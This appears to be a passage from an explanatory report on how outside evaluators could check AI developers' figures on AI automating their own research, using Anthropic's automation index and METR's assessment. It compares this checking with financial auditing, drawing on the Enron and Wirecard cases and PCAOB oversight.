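# Independent verification of the figures AI developers report on AI doing their research

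## What AI developers report about AI doing their research, and what outsiders can see

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The companies that build the most advanced systems now give part of that work to their own models. They publish figures on how much of the research the models do, how much more staff accomplish with them, how long a model can work without help, and how quickly the company's models are improving. Governments, investors and the public read these figures for signs that AI is speeding up its own development, but almost none of them can check the figures because the companies keep the underlying data internal.

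Many of the reported figures come from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, look at its internal data. METR spent about eleven weeks on the work and published its findings on 5 November.

### What the work consists of, and where AI takes part

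Developers build a new model in stages. Staff gather and clean the data the model will learn from, much of it text and code, and test ideas for its design and training in many small experiments. They then use a large part of the company's compute, the processing power of its specialised chips, for a training run that can last weeks or months. Afterwards they train the model further on practice tasks, rewarding correct answers. Throughout, somebody has to choose which ideas get compute.

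*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI R&D between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide how to allocate compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build the simulated environments in which models practise. The jobs overlap, and according to the report, there is too little data for a widely accepted picture of what AI R&D contains. A percentage "of AI R&D" therefore lacks an agreed denominator.

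AI entered AI research mainly on the engineering side, through agents, which are programs built on a language model that use a computer and carry out many steps by themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Models also grade other models' answers and filter training data on a very large scale. An employee of one developer told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments, far more than he could have made himself.

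Evidence on the scientific side is thinner. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a human had taken a poor detour. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, proposed the better next step in 64% of them. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't show how often the model would choose worse than a human who was on the right track.

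### Four kinds of figure

AI research automation is the share of the work of building AI systems that AI does. In the best-known current example, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work as of August 2026, up from below 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is a step on a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

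Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it, so an uplift of 2x means twice as much. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated their own uplift at around 12x on average, in informal polls on the company's messaging system.

Autonomy is how much of a piece of research an AI system can complete without human help. METR approximates it by the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

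Acceleration is how much faster a developer's models improve now than in a stated earlier period. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Automation, uplift and acceleration can each change while another stays the same. For example, a researcher might spend half of each week writing code for experiments and the other half planning them and reading the results. If an agent takes over all the coding, automation of her work rises from zero to 50%. She can now plan and read all week, so she can prepare at most twice as many experiments, an uplift of 2x, however fast the agent writes code. But if the company's chips were already fully used, the extra experiments wait in a queue and the number finished each month doesn't change.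 Unless she uses the freed time to pick better experiments, the models improve at the same pace as before, so acceleration stays at 1x.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated the uplift implied by a reported rise in code output, while noting that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good as the old, that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard model in economics, uplift is then U = M^β, where M is the factor by which code output grew and β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

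The speed-up for the whole company is smaller still than for one researcher, because research also depends on compute. Kwa used a rough rule from another analyst, Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If AI's contribution is counted only in the labour term, a 2.8x uplift speeds up research by about 1.8x. On these assumptions, the same change inside Anthropic is 8x, 2.8x or 1.8x, depending on what is being measured.

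Kwa says he is quite uncertain about the last of these numbers, β, and sets it at one half for simplicity. In his formulas, eight times as much code makes a company about 1.4 times as fast if β is 0.3, and 2.2 times as fast if β is 0.7. Readers of the published figure have to guess how a developer's researchers divide their time, which the developer knows or could find out.

### Why only the developer sees the data

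Developers use new models internally before releasing them, a practice called internal deployment, and they never release some models. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express links the acceleration and the productivity gains to models of this kind. Outsiders can buy access to released models and test them, but they can't do this with unreleased ones. Leaving out unreleased models changes the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put acceleration at 1.7x, and that METR attributed its own higher figure to the unreleased models it had been able to include.

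Testing models would not be enough to verify developers' figures, even if every model were public. A benchmark measures what a model can do on a set task, and Anthropic itself writes that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, says that most existing data comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much automation takes place in practice.

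The evidence that would show how much of AI developers' research is done by AI is in private records. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints METR's summary of what it saw at Anthropic, which included benchmark scores for internal models, compute spent on training, headcount, lines of code by team, spending on AI agents over time, internal surveys, and documents on research that models had done autonomously. None of this appears in a product, a price list or a scientific paper.

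Staff know much of what outsiders can't see, but they owe the company confidentiality. Even when METR interviewed key employees at Anthropic's invitation, the roughly 15 interviews left out particularly sensitive topics by prior agreement.

Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's public text, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The second reason is a safety argument, and it would apply equally to a regulator's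 published findings. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

Outside these arrangements, knowledge of AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### What depends on the figures

Developers tie some of their safety commitments to how much AI speeds up their research, so measurements of that speedup determine whether those commitments require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has a threshold at which AI would be doubling the pace of its progress, and in April 2026 it described itself as "well short" of that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early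 warning threshold.

Lawmakers may come to rely on the same measurements. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that policy specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and push companies that exceed a threshold to move resources into other work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists automated R&D among the risks that call for a larger government role and says transparency alone is no longer enough. Either kind of rule would work only if someone could establish how far a company has automated its research.

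The figures also matter to investors. In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the sale as possibly the biggest initial public offering ever. A buyer who believes that Claude leads a quarter of the company's research, and will soon lead half, will pay more for the shares than one who thinks Claude is just a good coding tool.

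Developers have reasons to report both high and low figures. A high figure suggests to investors, customers and recruits that the company is ahead, while a low one keeps it under a threshold that would bring expensive safeguards or new legal duties. Anthropic's published figures have drawn criticism as both too high and too low. The company concedes that its eightfold growth in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, while KSL reports that METR judged the public version of Anthropic's August risk report to have understated the acceleration then under way. Neither case shows an intention to mislead, but they do mean that an evaluator, the outside person or body that checks a developer's figures, should look as hard for understated acceleration as for inflated productivity.

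### Three questions for a check

An evaluator has three things to establish, and the order matters because each answer rests on the one before:

1. Did the developer calculate the figure in the way it states?
2. Does the figure measure what its name says?
3. Does the figure support the conclusion that the developer draws from it?

Recalculating a reported figure depends on definitions that headlines leave out. Anthropic's eightfold figure is an average per "active contributor", which Kwa notes the company defines as anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. That average falls when sales staff begin to submit small pieces of code, and it rises when occasional contributors stop, even if no engineer writes more code. The share of code that Claude writes also depends on what is counted. It is over 80% for code that enters the production codebase and, by the leadership's estimate,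 over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. An evaluator with access to the code repository can determine which code and which people were counted.

An accurate figure can still be mislabeled. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3x as fast, but the median change in the value of the work was only 1.4x to 2x. Either number could appear in a press release as "productivity". Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, with 130 respondents, produced a median of 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to state its view of the speed-up more precisely and suggested that a third party should ideally run such surveys. Self-reports can also be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source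 programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. The tools have improved greatly since then and Anthropic's staff know them well, so the slowdown probably does not carry over, but the experiment is still a reason to doubt that people can judge their own speed-up from how the work feels.

METR (2026) mainly criticized how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew its conclusion from its figures. The report used an internal survey of how staff used the company's models, among other evidence, to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and their framing could sway the answers, so the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a large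 acceleration well before AI can do all of the research, an objection that verifying the survey's numbers would not resolve.

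## How financial auditing makes a company's own figures credible, and where it has failed

Investors relied on companies' own figures long before AI developers began to publish theirs. Managers know what their company sold and owes, but outsiders don't, and managers benefit when the numbers look good. US law therefore requires listed companies to hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts each year. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2017), the US government's official journal, an audit narrows this gap in knowledge because an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects.

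### The steps of an audit

Suppose a software company reports revenue of $500 million and a pre-tax profit of $80 million. Its managers remain responsible for these figures even after an audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its standard for clean audit reports, *AS 3101*, requires the auditor to state that management is responsible for the accounts and that the auditor's job is to give an opinion on them.

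Managers have to follow published accounting rules, which define most of what a reported figure means. If a customer pays $1,200 on 1 October for a year's subscription, any competent accountant applying the rules would count $300 as revenue in that calendar year and $900 in the next.

The auditor then judges where error or fraud is likely. US auditors start by presuming that revenue carries a risk of fraud. At the software company, she would worry much more about sales staff recording January contracts in December than about the rent, since the landlord sends the same bill every month.

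She also sets materiality, the size of error that would change a reader's decision. Under PCAOB's *AS 2105*, which uses the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. To plan her work, the auditor has to turn this into a specific amount. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, here $4 million, though staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, have warned since 1999 against relying on it alone. For a single account such as revenue she sets a lower limit, say $2.5 million, because errors that are too small to matter individually can matter when added together. Some small errors also matter because of their subject, so a deal between the company and its chief executive deserves a stricter limit than one of the same size with a stranger.

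The auditor next examines the company's controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors. For example, the billing software might block an invoice until someone uploads a signed contract. The auditor checks whether this rule operated all year and who could override it. If the rule held, she can test fewer individual invoices.

An auditor tests some of a company's transactions, and the direction of the test determines what she can find. If she starts from recorded sales and looks for the contract and payment behind each, she can catch sales that never happened. To catch sales or debts that the company left out, she has to start from contracts, deliveries and bills and look for them in the accounts. She works from samples, using statistics to set their size, and writes to customers and banks to ask whether their records agree with the company's.

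At the end of the audit, the auditor adds up the errors, asks the managers to correct them and decides which opinion to give. If no material errors remain, she gives an unqualified ("clean") opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, she can also give a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for a matter she names. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are not fair, and a disclaimer means that she cannot give an opinion.

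### How much assurance a report gives

A full audit provides what auditors call reasonable assurance, meaning high confidence but not certainty, because the auditor examines only a sample, relies on judgement and may be given forged documents.

A review costs less than an audit and gives limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together, tests few individual items, and concludes only that nothing came up to suggest a material error. In agreed-upon procedures, the client and accountant agree on the checks beforehand, and the accountant reports the result of each without drawing a conclusion.

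Applied to Anthropic's claim that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, the reports might read like this:

| Type of work | What the accountant does | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Tests the controls over the ratings and traces a sample of rated tasks to the underlying records | "In our opinion, the 26% figure complies, in all material respects, with Anthropic's stated method." |
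| Limited assurance | Questions staff, compares totals, tests little in detail | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the 26% figure departs materially from Anthropic's stated method." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Works through a fixed list of checks | "We recalculated the share from the August task ratings and obtained 26%." |

A press release could call any of these "independently verified", even though a reader can conclude from the last wording only that the arithmetic is right, not that the ratings were.

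In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a comparable scale for audits of AI companies' safety and security claims. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend that the leading developers aim in the near term for AAL-2, which gives the auditor more access to non-public information and a view of the whole company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out materially significant deception. Financial auditors must already plan their work to detect material misstatement, whether from fraud or error.

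### Figures outside the accounts

An automation index isn't part of a company's accounts, so the standards for auditing accounts don't cover it. The closest professional standard is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board revised in 2013. It covers assurance on almost any subject, such as injury rates or carbon emissions, except historical financial information. It allows both reasonable and limited assurance.

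Under ISAE 3000, an accountant may not accept the work unless there are suitable criteria for judging the figure. The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers must be able to see them. The company may write them itself. An accountant could probably recompute Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per contributor from a published definition, but would find it harder to accept that definition as relevant if the company offered the figure as a measure of research productivity.

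ISAE 3000 also distinguishes between an accountant checking a figure the company has calculated and an accountant making the measurement herself. METR's 1.9x figure for acceleration at Anthropic is closer to the second, because METR produced its own estimate.

The same board approved a standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, in 2024. It replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability reports covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and it sets specific requirements for estimates and forward-looking statements. Carbon emissions are a useful precedent for AI research figures because staff estimate much of the total from fuel bills and standard conversion factors. But accountants who check emissions can rely on widely shared counting rules such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Even so, EU law requires only limited assurance on large companies' sustainability reports.

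In the United States, the SEC issued guidance in 2020 on the key performance indicators that listed companies discuss alongside their accounts, such as monthly active users or employee turnover. It says companies should define each indicator and explain how they calculate it, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If they change the method, they should consider disclosing the difference, the reasons and the effect on past figures. They also need internal controls over the numbers. The guidance would suit an automation index in a listed developer's annual report quite well, but it does not require any outsider to check the indicator. The auditor reads the parts of an annual report outside the accounts mainly for material inconsistencies with the accounts, and a made-up automation figure might not contradict them.

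### Enron and the auditor's income

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy trader Enron and also sold it advice. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by putting them in partnerships that it treated as independent, some run by its own chief financial officer. The accounting rules allowed this only if outside investors held capital at risk worth at least 3% of a partnership's assets. One partnership, Chewco, did not meet this requirement, but Enron still left it out of its accounts.

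Andersen's staff saw some of the problems in Enron's accounts. In 1997 they proposed corrections of $51 million. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen signed the accounts, saying the sum was immaterial. It had compared the $51 million with Enron's higher earnings in a "normal" year, not with the $105 million profit Enron reported for 1997. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The following month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed from the account an internal accounting expert who had objected to Enron's methods.

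In November 2001 Enron lowered the profits it had reported for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

No control kept the auditor's income from influencing its judgement. Andersen had the evidence about the $51 million, but financial pressure affected what it judged material. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars audit firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. The Act also requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and it created the PCAOB. Companies still pay their own auditors, and an experiment with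 environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, gives reason to worry about that arrangement.

### Who checks the auditors

The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes their standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly by risk and a few at random, and review selected areas, most often revenue, rather than repeating the whole audit.

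The main published result is the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates that the board published on 13 August 2026, along with earlier ones:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
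|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms they inspected, PCAOB staff found deficiencies in 46% of the audits reviewed for 2023 and 39% for 2024. A deficiency concerns the auditor's evidence, so the accounts may still be right, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte, where three of the 64 audits inspected were deficient. The rates also don't apply to all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) against treating inspection findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

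Some observers doubt the latest improvement. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that the trend of earlier years would have led to a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%, but the actual rate was 8%. The post puts the odds that chance explains EY's drop at 1 in 6,000, a calculation that Claude made and the author checked. The drop could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors picked.

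The author suspects that the firms got findings removed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. Each firm sees its report in draft and has 30 days to contest it before the board, after which it can ask the SEC for a review. The year before, all four reports carried the same date. This time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. Because the process is confidential, outsiders can't check the audit regulator's headline figure, for much the same reason that they can't check a developer's.

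The board has survived in court so far. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that its members' protection from removal was unconstitutional but left the board in place, as Federal News Network's *What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ruling means to agencies* (2010) reported. A newer lawsuit, which grew out of disciplinary cases against two anonymous auditors, challenges the board's funding, the appointment of its members, their remaining protections and its in-house hearings, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). The Trump administration's Justice Department defended the board, as Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025) notes. Plotnick's *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (2026) reports that a federal district court in Washington ruled for the board on 30 September 2026.

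The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has lost political support. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the board, the Senate removed that clause from the bill, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports. In November 2026 it approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m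 budget for 2027*.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. The last two years show a weakness of that model. A government that approves the inspector's standards, members and budget can make it more lenient without changing the law, and outsiders may notice only when inspection results improve.

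### Wirecard and the letter to the bank

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined the index of Germany's largest listed companies in 2018. It claimed large profits from business that partner companies in Asia handled for it, and said the proceeds were held in trustee accounts at foreign banks. EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and gave clean opinions on its financial statements through 2018.

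An auditor can check a company's bank balance by writing to the bank at an address she has found independently. The bank replies directly to her, so the company never handles the answer. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for three years EY had not obtained such confirmation from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion, and had instead accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

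In June 2020 two Philippine banks disowned documents that showed €1.9 billion in Wirecard's name. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, including listed ones. Warnings had come from outside the audit in 2019, when Financial Times journalists published insiders' allegations. Germany's financial regulator then temporarily banned bets that Wirecard's shares would fall and filed a criminal complaint against the reporters.

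A PCAOB standard requires US auditors to confirm cash with the outside parties that hold it, or get equally direct evidence, for financial years ending from mid-June 2025.

### How far the analogy holds for AI research

Much of the procedure for financial audits also applies to AI developers' figures. A developer can sign a precise statement, and an evaluator can decide how large an error would be material before seeing the data, then test the controls behind the figure, such as who rates the tasks and who can change a rating. Testing for both overstatement and understatement matters even more than in a financial audit, because developers have reasons to understate their automation. An evaluator who checks only the tasks that the company counted as AI-led will not find the ones it left out.

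The materiality standard is harder to meet. For a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic has crossed its 2x threshold, an error of 0.1 could be material, and the confidence interval around METR's 1.9x estimate is thirteen times that wide, although METR's figure measures something slightly different from the doubling in the threshold. An auditor who found this much uncertainty in a company's accounts would have to consider a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion.

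AI research has no agreed accounting rules. Under ISAE 3000, a company can publish its own criteria and have an accountant check its figure against them. This is only a partial remedy, because two developers could each report 26% with a clean opinion and mean different things.

Developers' figures on AI doing their research have no equivalent of double entry, the practice of recording every transaction in two places. A sale raises revenue, and it also raises either cash or the amount that customers owe. A company that invents sales therefore has to invent an asset as well, and an auditor can check whether that asset exists. Wirecard recorded its false profits as €1.9 billion in bank accounts. Its auditors could have exposed the fraud by writing directly to the banks. If a developer rates a task as AI-led when a researcher did most of it, there is no second record that the rating has to match.

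For some of the inputs, outside parties could play the role that the Philippine banks finally played. Cloud providers could confirm how much compute a developer rented, and payroll and tax records could confirm headcount. But these sources can't show whether Claude or a researcher did most of the work on an experiment. An evaluator has to judge that from logs from the company's own systems and estimates by its staff. Accountants find this kind of evidence difficult too. Ho and Flook report that the most common serious deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025 involved testing estimates and testing the data or reports that the auditors relied on.

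Annual audits would also be too slow for a figure that can change as much in six months as Anthropic's 26% did. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change.

AI evaluators could borrow a method that financial auditors use to report on confidential evidence. US auditors of most listed companies must describe their "critical audit matters", the points that required especially difficult judgement, and how they handled them. They generally don't have to reveal information the company has kept private unless readers need it to understand the problem. Investors also have the company's full accounts, whereas readers of Anthropic's automation index have only a few percentages, so an evaluator's opinion on the index would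 have to explain much more of the information behind those percentages.

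## Turning a reported figure into a claim that can be checked

AI research has no agreed accounting rules, so an evaluator must first rewrite each reported figure as a claim, a statement precise enough for an outsider to find true or false. The statement that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work is not yet precise enough, because two people with full access to Anthropic's records could arrive at different percentages without either making a mistake.

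A checkable percentage has to come with:

- what the developer counts, such as tasks, hours or lines of code;
- which teams and which kinds of work the count covers;
- how much weight each item gets;
- who rates the items, and under what instructions;
- the period;
- the margin of error.

Press coverage tends to lose these details. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, keeps the company's verb in quotation marks. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude collaborates with staff "for about 90% of their work", although Anthropic's figure of over 90% also includes work that Claude leads. She also reports that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. According to Mint, those percentages cover safety work in general, in one sample week in July. The 6% is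 a share of the compute used for AI R&D, and the 12% is a share of the compute used for the AI R&D that AI drives. An evaluator should therefore work from the developer's own text and confirm her reading with the company before testing anything.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its automation index on 17 September 2026 and described it as a prototype. The index uses Epoch AI's scale. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. AL1 and AL2 cover lighter uses of AI. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task under human supervision. At AL5, an AI system would find a problem, decide what work it requires, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a human.

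Epoch AI built the scale to rate types of task across the industry. In a post proposing a list of the tasks that make up AI R&D, it named over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far its staff thought current AI automates it. The staff drew up the list from published literature and brainstorming, called it a first attempt and asked readers to point out missing tasks. Anthropic applied the scale to work that people and agents had done at one company, which requires many more judgements about individual cases.

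To make those judgements, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, and used its own models to do the rating. The headline's 26% is the share of the work at AL4 in August 2026. Including AL3 raises the share to more than 90%. Anthropic found no measured area of its R&D in which Claude had reached AL5.

Subtracting the 26% leaves at least 64% of the work at AL3, the level just below "leads". The two levels differ in whether the AI does "large portions" of a task or "most" of it, and whether it works under close direction or supervision. If a slightly more generous rater moved one in ten AL3 items up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%.

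| Element | What Anthropic has stated | What an evaluator has to pin down |
|---|---|---|
| Thing counted | "AI R&D work" | Whether one item is a task, a project or an hour, and who divides projects into items |
| Coverage | The areas of R&D that it measured | Which areas it left out, and whether abandoned experiments and safety research count |
| Weighting | A share of the work | Whether items count equally or by human hours, compute or importance |
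| Rater | Its own models, reading Slack and other documents | Which model, with what instructions, and how often the staff who did the work agree |
| Period | February and August 2026 | Whether the records cover whole months, and whether the method stayed the same |
| Margin of error | Mint and Business Today report none | Sampling error and rating error, stated separately |

Weighting tasks by length instead of counting them equally could alone change the result several-fold. Suppose a team finished 100 tasks in August and Claude led 26 of them. If those 26 were bug fixes that would each take a skilled person one hour, and the other 74 would each take four, Claude led 26% of the tasks but only 8% of the hours. If Claude's tasks would each take four hours and the others one, it led 58% of the hours.

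The total also grows when agents do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month, one of them led by Claude, and then sets agents to run 34 extra experiments. Claude now leads 35 of 134 tasks, so the index rises from 1% to 26%, although Claude leads no more of the original tasks than before. Statisticians who measure inflation handle a similar problem by pricing a fixed basket of goods. An evaluator could also ask for the index on a fixed basket of tasks, such as the mix of work that Anthropic did in February.

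Written records probably overstate the AI's contribution. A researcher who thinks about a problem on a walk, or settles it in conversation, leaves little for a rater to read, whereas an agent's work is all text. Agents may also have written some of the messages in the record. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes agents taking part in the company's Slack chats. A model used as a rater may treat an agent's own progress report as an accurate account of who did what.

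Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work that AI produced. The company has checked a model's ratings against independent records in at least one other project, a study of how people use its coding agent. A model read session transcripts and assigned each to one of nine kinds of work, and Anthropic compared the labels with automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. Logs can confirm that code changed but don't record who led the work, so the same comparison would be a much weaker check on the automation index.

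The effect of wrong ratings depends on their direction. Let p be the true share of work at AL4, m the fraction of AL4 work that the rater misses, and f the fraction of other work that it wrongly promotes to AL4. Then

reported share = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the rater misses 10% of AL4 work (m) and wrongly promotes 10% of lower-level work (f), a reported 26% corresponds to a true share of only 20%. Anthropic reported under 1% for February, though, and a rater with an f of 10% would have produced a figure near 10% that month from its mistakes alone. If f was still 1% in August, the true share was at least 25%, and if the rater also missed a fifth of the AL4 work, it was about 32%. This reasoning assumes that the same model rated both months under the same instructions and that August's work was no harder to classify. The second assumption is doubtful, because far more of August's work may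 have been close to the AL4 threshold. An evaluator can estimate m and f directly by re-rating a sample.

The finding that nothing reached AL5 needs the same care, because the definition of AL5 is demanding. If a researcher picks a problem and Claude solves it without anyone checking the result, the work falls short of AL5 because a human chose the problem. It does not fit AL4 well either, because nobody supervised it. Such cases may be common. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. There could therefore be a good deal of work that no human looked at closely even if none reached AL5, and an evaluator would want a separate count of it.

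An evaluator could test every part of this version of the headline, whose details are invented: "We drew 2,000 tasks at random from those that our data, training and infrastructure teams closed in August 2026, and counted each task once. Of these, 26% met the attached definition of AL4 (95% confidence interval for sampling, 24% to 28%). We rated the tasks using the attached model and instructions. In a test on 300 tasks, the staff responsible agreed with 85% of the ratings."

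### The share of code that AI writes

Code looks easier to count because developers keep a record of every change, but the claim that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code produced conflicting headlines. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude accounts for more than 80% of code contributions, while The Decoder put the share at over 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* could be taken to mean the code that Claude itself is made of. The 80% figure is for code merged into production, and the 90% figure includes scripts and experiments.

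To make the claim testable, the developer first has to say which lines count. Programmers often add files generated by a tool, copy in other people's libraries or reformat thousands of lines without changing what the program does. Any of these can account for most of a month's total. The developer then has to list the repositories (the separate stores in which teams keep their code) that the figure covers, because programmers may work quite differently on research code that never reaches a product.

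Authorship is the hardest part to define. Suppose Claude drafts 1,000 lines, and an engineer deletes 400 of them and writes 200 of her own before merging the remaining 800. Claude wrote 600 of the merged lines, or 75%, and 83% of all the lines the two drafted. If the company credits Claude with every change it took part in, the share is 100%. Some companies are working on labels that would record authorship as the code is written. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a proposal by Cursor, which makes a code editor, for a standard way to mark AI-generated code.

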